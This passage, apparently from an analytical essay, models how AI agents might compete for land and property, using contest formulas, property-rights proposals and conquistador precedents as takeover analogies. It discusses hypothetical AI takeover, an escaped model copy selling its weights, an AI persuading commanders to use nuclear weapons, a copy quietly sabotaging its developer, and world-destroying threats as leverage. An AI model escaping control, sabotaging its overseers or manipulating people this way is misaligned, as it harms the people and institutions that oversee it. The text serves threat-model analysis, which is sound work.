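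It is hard to predict which prices would rise. An expansionist that builds power stations could make electricity cheaper for everyone, but it can't make more land on Earth. In the discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, one side points out that manufacturing's share of the economy shrank in the twentieth century because more productive factories made goods cheaper. Tasks that machines can't do could similarly become a larger share of the economy. A commenter replies that machines will eventually do every task, perhaps within 10 to 30 years, and that space will then be worth more to robots and computers than to people. The dates are a guess, but the point about space doesn't depend on them, because a tenant has to match what the highest bidder could earn from the same land.

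### Contests over rules and property

The tax on land is one rule that could ruin an agent without anyone breaking the law. Bales expects AI systems to seek influence over society as a whole mainly if their goals are long-term and large-scale, as those of most expansionist agents are. A satiated agent may not care who governs, but it needs the rules that protect its stock. Some philosophers would say that an expansionist able to change those rules at will already dominates the satiated agent, even if it never changes them.

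Economists often model a struggle over a rule or a piece of property with a simple formula:

chance of winning = share^m / (share^m + rest^m).

Here "share" is one side's share of the resources used in the contest, "rest" is the other side's, and m is a number that depends on the kind of contest. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* lists election campaigns, industrial disputes and lawsuits alongside military combat as contests of this general type. The result can also be the fraction of the prize a side wins, instead of its chance of winning all of it.

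| Share of resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 1 in 96 million |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99.98% |

The exponent m measures how strongly a lead in resources improves the chance of winning. A side with twice its opponent's resources has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, but 16 to 1 if m is 4. A majority of resources therefore gives little advantage when m is low, and small agents remain dangerous, but a share slightly above half is nearly enough to win when m is high.

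Nobody knows what m would be for AI agents. Estimating it would require records of many contests between sides with different resources, and such records don't seem to exist. The value probably varies between contests. Size hardly matters if one software flaw lets anybody into a rival's computers, but it matters a great deal if the richer side can prolong a lawsuit until the poorer one runs out of money. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the exponent a technology parameter and simply tries different values, mostly below 1.

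One simulation puts 10,000 agents on a grid, where some cooperate, some exploit cooperators and some fight their neighbours for resources. Fighting only moves wealth between agents, and every agent loses a tenth of its holdings each round, so total wealth drains to nothing if no cooperators are left. An expansionist that lived by taking from others would likewise need some of them to keep producing.

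The formula may be wrong. It depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so 60 units against 40 gives the same chance as 600 against 400. Hirshleifer also considers a version that depends on the difference between them. If a lead of 20 units gives a 60 per cent chance of winning in that version, a lead of 200 gives 98 per cent. A growing economy would then make contests more one-sided even if nobody's share changed. The economist Ewerhart objects that the ratio version doesn't match accounts of military practice, which suggest that each extra unit of force helps more than the last until a side has caught up with its opponent, and less after that.

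A small agent can also try repeatedly. Suppose the expansionist challenges a protective rule once a year, and a single victory abolishes the rule for good. With m = 1 and 10 per cent of all resources, it has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven years. With m = 4, it would need about 4,500 years to have an even chance.

How united the others are also matters. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a struggle between a movement that defends humans and one that wants AI to replace them, and either movement can split. When the replacement movement is strong, the human side does best if it is fully united.

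The contest formula gives a similar result. Suppose the expansionist in the opening example fights the other ninety-nine agents one at a time and adds each loser's unit to its own. With m = 1, its chance of beating all of them is 1 per cent, the same as if it fought them all at once. With m = 4, its chance is 46 per cent, compared with 1 in 96 million against all of them together, because only the first fight is even and it has more units than each later opponent. This calculation ignores what the winner loses in each fight, but it shows why a high m protects a majority only if its members defend one another.

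### What property rights and defence would change

Secure property rights would prevent the expansionist from taking the satiated agents' stock, but not from outbidding them for land. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts and hold property, mainly to keep humans safe, because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. In AXRP's *48* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Assadi argues that AI systems with property rights would come to rely heavily on the property system, so they wouldn't undermine it by stealing from humans or killing them.

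This gives an agent with many rivals a good reason to respect property. The reason is weaker for an agent that owns 99 per cent of everything, since hardly anyone is left who could take its wealth if the system collapsed. *Malthusian competition not as bad as it seems* also offers a reassurance that holds only while everyone respects property rights. One commenter replies that people don't respect them even now, citing constant disputes over who may use valuable assets.

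An expansionist might leave small holdings alone because taking them isn't worth the trouble. Suppose the ninety-nine satiated agents have 99 units and the expansionist has 9,900. Taking everything they own would increase its holdings by 1 per cent. At a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, it would gain as much in about five weeks without taking anything, so even a short war wouldn't be worth fighting. But once it runs out of room for growth, it can gain more only by taking other agents' property.

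Bales also suggests that an AI system might prefer trade to force because its victims could retaliate or form alliances with other AI systems. Trade also gives each side more to lose from war, but research he cites suggests that this deters war better between two partners than among many. An expansionist with ninety-nine suppliers doesn't depend much on any one of them.

A long planning horizon doesn't necessarily make an agent more peaceful. *Economics of Conflict*, a research overview, includes models in which longer horizons lead to open conflict instead of settlement. One possible reason is that a victory today saves the winner from having to arm itself in every later year. The overview also covers cases where the more productive party gets the smaller share. An expansionist that excels at business could therefore lose to one that is better at fighting.

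Defenders may also have an advantage. Suppose each unit of resources counts double in defence. With m = 4, an attacker with 60 per cent of all resources then wins 24 per cent of the time instead of 84 per cent, and needs two-thirds of all resources for an even chance. If each unit counted tenfold, the attacker would need 91 per cent. But a fixed advantage only delays an attacker that keeps growing faster. With a 5-point growth gap, the attacker reaches an even chance 14 years later if the defenders' advantage is twofold, and 46 years later if it is tenfold.

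Resistance can also reduce what an attacker stands to gain. In a model in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), whatever the defender spends comes out of the territory that the attacker hopes to win. If the territory is worth $10 million, the defender spends $4 million of that resisting, and the attacker spends $5 million, the attacker wins but gains only $1 million. The paper concludes that any additional fixed cost of taking part would help discourage aggression. A court that reliably fined attackers might therefore deter many of them, provided it could still make the expansionist pay.

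### An agent worth more than its bank balance

An expansionist may not need a majority of resources to become dangerous, and it may start with a much larger share than its cash suggests. Xu and Shulman imagine that a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training an AGI called Alice, and that a copy of Alice escapes. The copy has no money, but it has its own weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. A rival company, Beta, would pay a lot for them.

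To estimate the price, Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the available profits, and that Beta would get 10 to 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from these assumptions, but the upper one leaves out the halving and should be $750 billion.

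Starting with either sum would greatly shorten the time an agent needs to catch up. With a 5-point growth gap, an agent with $1 million would need 396 years to match the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. It would need 180 years if it started with $50 billion and 126 years if it started with $750 billion.

Xu and Shulman think that an escaped model could be worth a sizeable fraction of the world's wealth, as long as investors see AGI coming. They quote Christiano's argument that if somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world, in return for six months of enormous profits. Investors who understand this will bid up the price of chips and researchers until the return on training a model is perhaps threefold, but not thirtyfold. The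 market for these models would then be a moderate fraction of the world economy, and an escaped model would be worth a corresponding amount.

Ben Pace, a commenter on the post, doubts that competition would only halve the profits, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production, which is very low for software. Xu replied that he had briefly looked for evidence on how this works in practice and found none. If competition left only a twentieth of the profits instead of half, the weights would be worth $5 billion to $75 billion.

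The sale would bring the agent money, but it might also help competitors such as Beta, which would get the same technology and narrow the growth gap. The argument also gives an expansionist no head start if it runs on the same model as the warehouse agent and the archive agent, because all three would have the same intellectual property. An agent that stays within the law can't sell its weights if they belong to the company that trained it.

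### When "resources" is a poor measure

All of these calculations treat resources as a quantity that one agent has and another lacks. Donald Hobson, who rejected the hedge-fund comparison in a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, thinks this is a mistake. Money and machines can officially belong to one party while serving another. An AI with no nuclear weapons could send a carefully written message that gets a country's commanders to use theirs as the AI wants, while believing it was their own idea. A decisive invention might also require only insight and common laboratory equipment.

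Bounded agents that take instructions from people are exposed to this kind of persuasion. The expansionist doesn't have to defeat the warehouse agent if it can persuade the owner to sell the warehouse. Christiano likewise argues that changing a person's mind is enough to redirect an AI that does whatever that person wants. Threats can also work without a majority. In one of his examples, agents with 1 per cent of all resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents holding the other 99 per cent can't usefully make the same threat, because they want the world to survive.

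Daniel Kokotajlo, who also commented on the post, lists advantages that the escaped Alice might have over Alpha. The copy of Alice still inside the company could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine its plans. Alice can also ignore laws that Alpha has to obey. The two sides need different things to win, so Alice might benefit from a disaster that left everybody poor. But Alpha may find it easier to get the government to use force.

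These objections are convincing about sudden takeovers, but resources still matter. Alice needs computers to run on, and persuasion and theft probably work better for an agent that has the resources for many attempts. In terms of the contest formula, Hobson and Kokotajlo mostly describe contests with a low m, or agents that are far more effective per unit of resources than their rivals. An expansionist with ordinary abilities has no such advantage.

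### The conquistador cases

Kokotajlo's *Cortés Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* gives three examples of small forces that took control of very large territories. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later had conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

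Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. He also credits the conquerors with greater diplomatic and strategic skill, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for over a century. He infers that an AI might take over without godlike technology if it were somewhat better equipped and more cunning than its opponents.

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The two sides were roughly the same size, and the Spaniards, who later betrayed their allies, made up about 1 per cent of the winning one. So the battle is weak evidence that a tiny force can beat a huge one, but better evidence that a tiny group can end up leading a huge coalition. An expansionist agent might similarly recruit impatient agents against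 satiated ones.

Several readers argued that the conquests succeeded mainly because of European diseases. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that it arrived after his campaign was well under way, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even a 90 per cent loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger on paper than the invaders. But a society that loses 90 per cent of its people may also lose its chain of command, which would reduce its power by much more than 90 per cent.

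Technology may have mattered more than he allows. One reader cites a military historian who says Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of comparable societies in Europe and Asia. AI agents that buy their models and chips from the same suppliers are unlikely to differ that much.

The evidence also comes largely from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portray the local people as childlike, so stories of Spanish cunning and native gullibility deserve some suspicion. Kokotajlo stressed that he isn't a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail. He has since read several histories, and says in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

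He chose successful conquerors, so his examples could exaggerate how often small forces win. He replies that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that he didn't pick them from a long list of failures. Even so, later societies sometimes resisted similar pressure. Japan in the 1850s was far behind the Western powers in technology, but it modernised its army and economy and kept its independence.

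The British East India Company is a closer parallel to an agent that starts by trading. It sent Robert Clive to Bengal with instructions to set up a modest trading post and stay out of local politics. Instead, he persuaded the commander of the ruler's army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey. The Company made £2.5 million from the victory and later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

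One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why such takeovers are rare today, and suggested that powerful countries might punish anyone who attempted one. No outside power was likely to punish an attack on the Aztecs.
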